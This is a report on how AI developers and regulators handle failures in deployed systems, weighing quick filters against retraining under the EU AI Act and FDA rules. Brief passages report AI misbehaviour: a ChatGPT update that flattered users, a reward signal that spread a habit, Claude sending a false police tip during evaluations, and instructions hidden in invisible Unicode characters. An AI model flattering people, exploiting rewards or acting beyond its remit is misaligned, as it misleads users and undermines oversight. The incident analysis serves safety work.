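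But Articles 72 and 73 govern no systems for now, because of two other provisions. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and so does not yet apply. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before Chapter III applies, unless their designs change significantly from that date on. The exemption covers the whole Act except its list of prohibited practices, and it therefore applies to any high-risk system on sale in December 2026.

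On the best reading, Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but no provider has to follow them before 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems or 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A court could disagree, because Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" and the chapter's sections have different dates. Lawmakers seem to have expected the monitoring and reporting duties to start at the same time as the Chapter III requirements. For machinery, the European Union's 2026 regulation calls for equivalent monitoring and reporting rules by 2 August 2028, when the requirements for Annex I systems start.

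### Whether the AI Act favours filters over repairs

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the provider later makes a "substantial modification", the system needs a new assessment.

This could give companies a reason to avoid structural changes. Retraining alters the model and may require a new assessment, while a filter doesn't change the model and can be deployed the same day. A company short of time or money would add the filter and never repair the model.

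The legal definition supports this argument only in part. A change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention filters or retraining. It applies to changes to an AI system, and a filter is part of the system even though it isn't part of the model.

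Consider an invented hiring tool that goes on sale in January 2028. The original assessment covers retraining every three months on new applications, with fixed tests. In June, monitoring shows that the tool ranks people lower if they have taken parental leave. The provider has several possible responses, and it is also considering a new use for the tool:

| Change | Planned in the original assessment? | Substantial modification? |
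|---|---|---|
| Switch off the ranking | No | Unlikely |
| Hide career gaps from the model with a filter | No | Yes, if it affects compliance, for example by making rankings less accurate |
| Carry out the quarterly retraining | Yes | No |
| Retrain on a new source of data | No | Probably |
| Use the tool for promotions as well | No | Yes, because its purpose changes |

It is also unclear whether "affects" includes improvements. If it does, any unplanned change that brings a faulty system into compliance, such as a successful filter, is a substantial modification, and the provider would need a new assessment for doing what Article 20 requires. If it covers only changes that might make compliance worse, both filters and retraining could fall outside the definition. This is one of the points the European Commission needs to settle in the guidelines on substantial modification that Article 96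 requires it to write.

Even under the narrower reading, filters would still have a practical advantage over retraining because their effects are easier to check. An engineer can list every application that a filter alters. Retraining can change any ranking, so the provider needs a broad set of tests to show that it hasn't caused a regression. Because retraining is riskier, a careful company would run those tests even if no law required them.

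The cost of a new assessment also varies. For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself. Only biometric systems in Annex III may need an outside body. Medical devices often need one, so providers probably have a stronger incentive to avoid a structural change to a sepsis model than to a hiring tool.

### Older systems and deployers

The argument is much stronger for systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin. Under Article 111(2), these systems stay outside the Act until their designs change significantly. Their providers can keep selling new copies as long as the design stays the same. A significant redesign makes a system subject to all the Act's high-risk requirements at once, along with a conformity assessment.

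Suppose the hiring tool had gone on sale in 2026 instead. If the provider discovered the parental leave problem in 2028, adding a small filter would probably leave the tool exempt, while a thorough redesign would end the exemption. The provider would also be less likely to discover the problem, because Article 72 would not require it to monitor the tool. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but has no end date for private employers' tools.

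Deployers face a similar choice, because an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk hiring tool becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on the provider's duties. The 2026 regulation makes this easier by requiring the original provider to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and to give access for testing. Even so, an employer that finds a fault has good reason to switch the tool off or ask the provider to repair it before trying to retrain it.

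### The FDA's change control plans

Under US law, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes described in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another review.

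The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making it, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks

For example, the FDA might approve a plan that lets the manufacturer of a sepsis model retrain it every six months on recent patients, using the same inputs and the same type of model. Each new version would have to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases, and the share it catches could not fall by more than three percentage points in any age group.

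After the first retraining, overall sensitivity rises from 81% to 84%, but among patients over 80 it falls from 80% to 74%. Because of that drop, the plan doesn't allow the manufacturer to release this version. The manufacturer adds more records of older patients and retrains the model. This time sensitivity in that group falls by only one point, so the manufacturer can release the update without asking the FDA. The plan doesn't cover adding doctors' notes as a new input or using the model for children.

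A useful plan specifies how many cases the manufacturer must test, as well as the pass mark. With only 100 sepsis cases among patients over 80, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so chance alone could make a harmless update fail the three-point limit or let a harmful one pass. With 1,600 cases, the standard error is one point.

### Measuring medical AI in use

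A change control plan governs only updates, so a manufacturer that never updates its model can follow its plan while drift makes the model less accurate. US manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. But a report depends on someone suspecting the device, which is unlikely when a sepsis model misses a case.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. It asked which metrics and data sources people use, how they detect drift, what triggers a response, and how clinicians' behaviour affects the results. The same problems made the Epic model hard to evaluate. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA presented this as a request for early input, not as draft guidance, so it created no new requirement for manufacturers to measure performance.

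### How far change plans remove the incentive

With a change plan, retraining can involve no more legal delay than adding a filter. The AI Act allows something similar, because its definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment. The European Commission advises providers of high-risk systems to anticipate such changes in their risk management. Providers can therefore avoid much of the delay by planning changes before release.

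Plans help less with failures that nobody expected. Epic's second sepsis model used a different kind of algorithm and a different definition of sepsis. These were the changes the first model most needed, but a plan for retraining it would hardly have covered them. A manufacturer could write a broader plan that allowed "any change that improves accuracy", but then the regulator would have almost nothing to check.

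US rules don't give filters a general exemption either. Raising the threshold for sepsis alerts, for example, could significantly affect safety and so require a new review. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, restoring a device to the version the agency last cleared generally needs no new review, which favours a rollback or a simple bug fix over a redesign.

Providers could use the planning rules to cover both steps of a repair. A hiring tool's original assessment could describe a filter for unfair rankings, the retraining that would follow, and the tests the new model must pass before engineers remove the filter. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on change plans requires this, and neither sets a deadline for replacing a filter with a repair to the model.

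## Choosing between a quick mitigation and a structural change

In the eight cases, the first response took anywhere from a few days to almost three months, and what followed varied just as much:

| Case | Who raised the alarm | First measure and delay | Later change | Did the first measure end? | Evidence that either worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos labels | A user | Label block, announced soon after his complaint in 2015 | None published | Not by the last published test, in 2023 | The label stopped appearing; the state of the classifier is unknown |
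| Sepsis alerts at Michigan Medicine | Nurses | Alerts off, 3 to 4 weeks after the first COVID-19 patient | New Epic model, in use there from late 2024 | Yes, on an unpublished date | Better predictions; effect on deaths unknown |
| Flattering ChatGPT update | Users | New system prompt after 3 days, rollback complete after 5 | GPT-5, trained against flattery | Yes, when GPT-5 became the default | 69% to 75% less flattery in OpenAI's A/B tests |
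| Claude's degraded answers | Users | Rollbacks 8 to 18 days after two of the faults began | Exact ranking of words, corrected routing | Apparently, once the exact method was ready | Anthropic reported the faults resolved, without figures |
| ChatGPT and users in distress | Users and a bereaved family | Break reminders in August 2025, routing a month after the lawsuit | Retrained default model, October 2025 | Routing reportedly ended for free users in December 2025 | Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies |
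| Waymo and school buses | Bus cameras and a television station | None; Waymo declined to pause | Hotfix, fully installed 8 weeks after the Atlanta incident | Not applicable | Violations continued into January; Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
| Claude's false police tip and similar actions | Anthropic, 72 days after the tip | Live web access cut for evaluations within 11 days of discovery | Change to training, announced in October 2026 | Not as of October 2026 | None published |
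| Deployment simulation | OpenAI, before release | None needed | Developers can change or delay the new model | Not applicable | Right about the direction of 12 of 13 large changes; worst forecast 21 times too low |

Unlike the rest, deployment simulation looks for failures before release. A developer that forecasts a problem can keep the old model in service while engineers work on the new one, so users only wait longer for the improvements. But OpenAI's method can't forecast very rare failures, so developers will still find some after release.

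In six of the seven incidents, people outside the company that built the system were the first to report the failure. That may exaggerate how often developers miss their own failures, since a fault that a monitor catches within an hour rarely makes the news. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a lower figure in a larger sample of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including the company's own engineers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

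Engineers acted fastest when they could undo a recent change, as with the flattering update. Google had no earlier version that was known to be safe, and neither did OpenAI when it worked on ChatGPT's responses to users in distress. Waymo traced its fault to a recent release but fixed it with new software instead of restoring the earlier version.

None of the companies appears to have published how much harm its first measure prevented. Nearly all the figures in the table are for the later changes. Engineers install a mitigation in a hurry, usually for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. As a result, teams often have to guess how well a similar measure would work next time.

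Chen and colleagues also sorted Microsoft's most serious generative AI incidents by cause and by how engineers ended them. Faulty code caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. They ended 15.2% by rolling back a change and 22.4% with an improvised fix, such as blocking a user who had got around a limit. New code takes time to write, test and release, and engineers on call have tight deadlines. The study doesn't show how many of the code faults were repaired after the incidents ended. Most of the incidents were slow services or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output.

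### A simple decision model

A rough calculation can help a team compare its options:

harm avoided = failure rate × exposure × severity × share prevented × time in force − harm and lost use caused by the measure

Exposure is the number of uses in a given period, such as a week. Severity is the harm done by one failure. The team can measure severity in any unit, as long as it uses the same unit for the harm and lost use that the mitigation or structural change causes.

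A hypothetical pharmacy chain's chatbot answers 500,000 questions about medicines a week. One answer in 10,000 gives a dangerously wrong dose, or 50 a week. The team counts refusing a harmless question as one point of harm and giving a wrong dose as 100. If the team does nothing, the chatbot causes 5,000 points of harm a week from wrong doses.

Engineers can install a filter today. It stops 80% of the wrong doses, worth 4,000 points a week, but also refuses 2,000 harmless questions, so it avoids a net 2,000 points. Retraining takes eight weeks. The retrained model stops 90% of the wrong doses, worth 4,500 points a week, and introduces new errors worth 500, so it avoids a net 4,000. Over a year, the choices compare as follows:

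| Choice | Weeks 1 to 8 | Weeks 9 to 52 | Points avoided in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 8 × 2,000 = 16,000 | 44 × 2,000 = 88,000 | 104,000 |
| Retraining only | 0 | 44 × 4,000 = 176,000 | 176,000 |
| Both, and the filter stays on | 8 × 2,000 = 16,000 | 44 × 2,400 = 105,600 | 121,600 |
| Both, and the filter comes off in week 9 | 8 × 2,000 = 16,000 | 44 × 4,000 = 176,000 | 192,000 |

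The best choice is to use the filter until the retrained model is ready. But if the team forgets to remove the filter then, the result is worse than never having installed it. The retrained model gives only five wrong doses a week. The filter stops four of them and still blocks 2,000 harmless questions.

### Inputs that change the answer

If the other inputs stay the same, these are the points at which the answer changes:

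| Input | Value in the example | Turning point | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a wrong dose | 100 points | Above 500 points | The filter is worth keeping after retraining |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 20,000 | The filter does more harm than good from the start |
| Time needed to retrain | 8 weeks | Over 26 weeks | The filter alone beats retraining alone over the year |
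| Remaining life of the chatbot | 52 weeks | Under 16 weeks | The filter alone beats retraining alone |
| New errors from retraining | 500 points a week | Over 2,500 points a week | From week 9, the old model with the filter beats the retrained model |

If the true failure rate is half the team's estimate, the filter does harm. A team can easily overestimate by that much, because a grader's false alarms can double the apparent rate of a rare failure.

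The limit on new errors is also tight. The 2,500 points could come from just 25 new errors a week as serious as a wrong dose, which is a rate of one in 20,000 answers. By the rule of three, to be 95% confident that the retrained model's rate was below one in 20,000, the team would have to check 60,000 of its answers and find no such error.

Outsiders rarely have enough data to apply the formula to a real case. For the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI published the number of weekly users, but not how often ChatGPT flattered them or how much of the flattery the new system prompt prevented.

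### Where the model fails

Under the formula, enough small inconveniences can outweigh a death. For example, a restriction might cause 2,000 points of inconvenience a week and remove a one-in-1,000 weekly chance that someone dies. It does more harm than it prevents if a death counts as one million points, because it then prevents only 1,000 points of expected harm a week, but it is worthwhile if a death counts as three million. Nobody can measure the right number, and whichever one the team uses, the chance of a death within a year without the restriction is about 5%. A team that is unsure should restrict first, because it can lift an unnecessary restriction the following week but can't reverse a death.

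The model also gives little guidance when the failure rate is unknown. If reviewers find no wrong doses in 10,000 answers, the true number could still be anything from zero to about 150 a week. The filter's weekly value would then lie between −2,000 and +10,000 points. Incident reports don't supply the rate, because they rarely include how many uses went well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), which applies methods from industrial engineering to AI, uses such reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. It also warns that a change to the prompt, the AI model or a tool can invalidate earlier measurements.

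Totals can hide an unfair distribution of harm. Suppose 50,000 of the pharmacy's questions are in Spanish, and these receive 1,500 of the 2,000 needless refusals. If wrong doses are equally common in every language, the sums for the two groups are very different:

| Language | Wrong doses stopped each week | Points gained | Needless refusals | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4 | 400 | 1,500 | −1,100 |
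| Other | 36 | 3,600 | 500 | +3,100 |
| All | 40 | 4,000 | 2,000 | +2,000 |

The filter helps customers on average but leaves Spanish speakers worse off. Similarly, in the Waymo case, passengers benefited when the cars kept running, while schoolchildren bore the risk. Weighing the benefits and harms separately for each group shows the team which group the measure would leave worse off, though it doesn't settle what is fair.

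### How mitigations accumulate

The calculation so far has treated each measure separately, but every mitigation changes the system that engineers will later have to repair. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) described this as a form of technical debt, the extra work later that results from working quickly now. They accept that engineers can have good reasons to take on such debt, but add that "all debt needs to be serviced."

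A correction cascade begins when a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. Instead of retraining the model, the team trains a small second model to correct the original output, and it may later add another correction on top. Each correction fits the particular errors of the model beneath it, so improving that model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock".

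Suppose a moderation model gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and the software blocks anything above 0.7. The model scores short messages 0.2 too low, so engineers add 0.2 to those scores. A year later, another team retrains the model and removes the error, but the software still adds 0.2. The old model scored a harmless short message 0.4, which the correction raised to 0.6, so the software allowed it. The new model scores the same message 0.6, the correction raises it to 0.8, and the software blocks it. Users see more mistakes even though the model has improved. A team that didn't know about the correction might blame the new model and go back to the old one.

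Sculley and colleagues suggest teaching the original model to make the correction itself, by giving it inputs that distinguish the cases. Here, the engineers could have given the model the length of each message. Otherwise, the team can accept the extra work of a separate model for the new problem.

Filters, routing rules and prompts can depend on a model's faults in the same way. OpenAI's routing of distressed users, for example, could have made replies worse after the company retrained the default model. Removing an old measure can also be risky, as Anthropic found with the workaround that had been hiding a second fault.

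Filters also break. Malfunctioning content filters were the main symptom in 3.8% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, or about a quarter of those involving bad output. Some filters let harmful text through, and others blocked valid requests. Each added filter also increases needless refusals. If each one wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, five filters together block 4.9% and ten block 9.6%.

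Patches also accumulate in system prompts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Training had also spread the habit to answers without that personality.

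OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex, that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". It was sensible to patch the current model and also repair the problem for later ones. However, *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the instruction appeared twice in a 3,500-word prompt. Engineers often test a prompt by removing one line at a time. If they remove one copy of the instruction, the other may still work, so each copy could look useless.

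Lines in a prompt can also interact. Anthropic found that the instruction that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 did so in combination with other prompt changes. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had added it while preparing for Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, but it also affected two older models. A prompt with ten optional lines has 1,024 possible combinations, far more than most teams could test thoroughly.

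### When a filter is the better repair

Retraining is not necessarily safer than adding a filter because, unlike a filter, it can make any previously correct answer wrong. Sculley and colleagues sum up the difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The flattering ChatGPT update was a retrained model, and Waymo's fault came with a routine software release.

Retraining doesn't always remove the cause either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train a model to behave better. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to handling incidents with advanced AI models, points out that this method can steer a model away from dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them. Someone may still find a prompt that brings those outputs back. In such a case, retraining is closer to a quick mitigation, such as a filter, than the term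 "structural change" suggests.

Some filters are trained classifiers, which engineers can test and retrain without touching the main model and can reuse across several generations of it. Sidhu and colleagues describe companies that use several such layers. Fast classifiers check requests and answers as they arrive, slower ones examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other monitors periodically review the logs. A company may want to keep a blocking classifier like Anthropic's for irreversible actions, no matter how well it trains the main model.

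Even a simple filter can be a complete repair. Chen and colleagues describe Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but can be read by a language model. An attacker could use them to hide instructions in a user's request. Microsoft's engineers added a few lines of code that delete these characters before the request reaches the model. Training the model to ignore hidden text would have taken longer and might not have worked every time. The filter has little downside, although it would turn the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters, into plain black flags.

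A filter can reasonably stay in place permanently if it catches new variants of the failure, blocks few harmless requests and has someone to maintain it. The block on hidden characters easily meets these conditions, but the pharmacy's filter doesn't, because it blocks 50 harmless questions for every wrong dose it stops.

### Graded responses

O'Brien and colleagues recommend choosing possible responses before anything goes wrong. They list five types, which affect different parts of the formula:

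| Response | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an abuser, or serve only approved customers | Lowers exposure |
| Limit how often people use the model | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Lowers exposure |
| Restrict a capability or feature | Filter outputs | Lowers the failure rate |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications | Lowers severity |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw it from the market | Reduces exposure to zero |

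Developers can combine these responses, but the more drastic a response is, the higher its threshold should be. The pharmacy might add a filter after one confirmed wrong dose, stop the chatbot from answering any questions about doses if the error rate passed one in 5,000, and shut it down if a customer was poisoned. Blocking individual users wouldn't help, because they aren't causing the errors.

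O'Brien and colleagues wrote their guide for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and for models that a company controls on its own servers. A company largely can't enforce the restrictions once people can download the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the guide, adds that such a plan needs continuous logging and monitoring as well as thresholds, so that people know when to act.

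The plan also has to give someone the authority to act. Software should respond automatically when a person would be too slow, for example when a model is about to output instructions for making a pathogen. For other failures, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers consider sharing the authority. They cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line trigger a pause. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering update but had no similar way to trigger a pause.

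Stopping a system gets harder as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. A hospital or emergency service might not cope with a sudden shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to agree on a fallback with such customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

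### Corrective and preventive action

Once the immediate harm has stopped, someone still has to remove its cause. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which fixes the underlying problem. Makers of drugs and medical devices use a similar practice called corrective and preventive action, or CAPA. A correction deals with the immediate problem, a corrective action removes its cause, and a preventive action stops a similar problem from occurring elsewhere.

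At the pharmacy, the filter is the correction. Engineers then discover that one table in the training data mixed up doses for adults and children. Repairing the table and retraining the model is the corrective action. Checking every other table for the same mistake is the preventive action, and it may be the most valuable of the three because it can stop other wrong doses before they reach a customer.

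Pan and colleagues recommend a similar loop from reliability engineering, called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). They treat retraining a model, or tightening the limits on what an agent may do, as a repair that engineers must record and test again. The loop should end with evidence that the failure has become rarer, which requires a consistent way of counting. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no agreed rule on whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or several. A team should settle this before the repair, because changing how it counts afterward could make the repair look successful.

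### An owner and an expiry date

People have little reason to remove an old filter. If the failure returns, whoever removed the filter gets blamed, but nobody gets blamed for 2,000 needless refusals a week. Each mitigation therefore needs a named owner responsible for the problems it causes as well as the failures it prevents. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a clear owner for the whole response process, such as a security team that works around the clock.

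Sculley and colleagues recommend periodically checking old experimental branches of code to see which ones engineers can remove. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. They don't call for expiry dates, but giving a mitigation an expiry date applies the same idea and sets the date of the check in advance.

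When the date arrives, the owner should decide whether to keep the filter. It should not switch off automatically, because the repair may be late. The pharmacy could choose week 10, two weeks after it expects to finish retraining, and the owner would then check the filter's log. Stopping 20 wrong doses a week is just enough to justify 2,000 refusals, so the owner should remove the filter if it stops fewer than 20. If retraining is late and the filter still stops 40 a week, the owner should renew it and set a new date.

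Some mitigations would pass every yearly review. Google, for example, could probably keep justifying its block on the "gorilla" label. But each review would also require the company to test the classifier behind the block and record whether it had improved.

Anthropic now similarly tells its Claude Code engineers to apply a model-specific change only to the model it is meant for. If they follow this guidance, a prompt line that corrects one model's wordiness won't carry over to the next model by default. Anthropic also promised a "soak period" for any change that might make Claude less capable, so that it can observe the change before releasing it more widely.

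### Turning incidents into tests

Even when a team removes a filter, it can keep the failures that led to the filter as permanent tests, as OpenAI did with flattery and Anthropic with stray characters. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends running a maintained set of known cases whenever a prompt or model changes. It also recommends running the tests between releases, because a supplier may change a model without telling customers.

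The pharmacy should test the exact question that failed, along with paraphrases and questions about other medicines, because engineers may have repaired only the original wording. It should also test similar questions that the chatbot ought to answer, to catch needless refusals. Each question should run many times. If a fault appears in one answer out of ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, but 30 runs will reveal it about 96% of the time.

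The team should run the whole test set with the filter on, to see what customers would receive, and again with it off, to see whether the model itself has improved enough that the team can remove the filter.

If an update fails a test, someone should have to approve releasing it anyway and write down the reason. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 despite lower scores on some of its mental-health tests. Such a decision may be reasonable if the decline is small and the update has other benefits. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend asking after each incident why earlier checks missed it. At the pharmacy, the reason might be that every question in the old test set was about adults.
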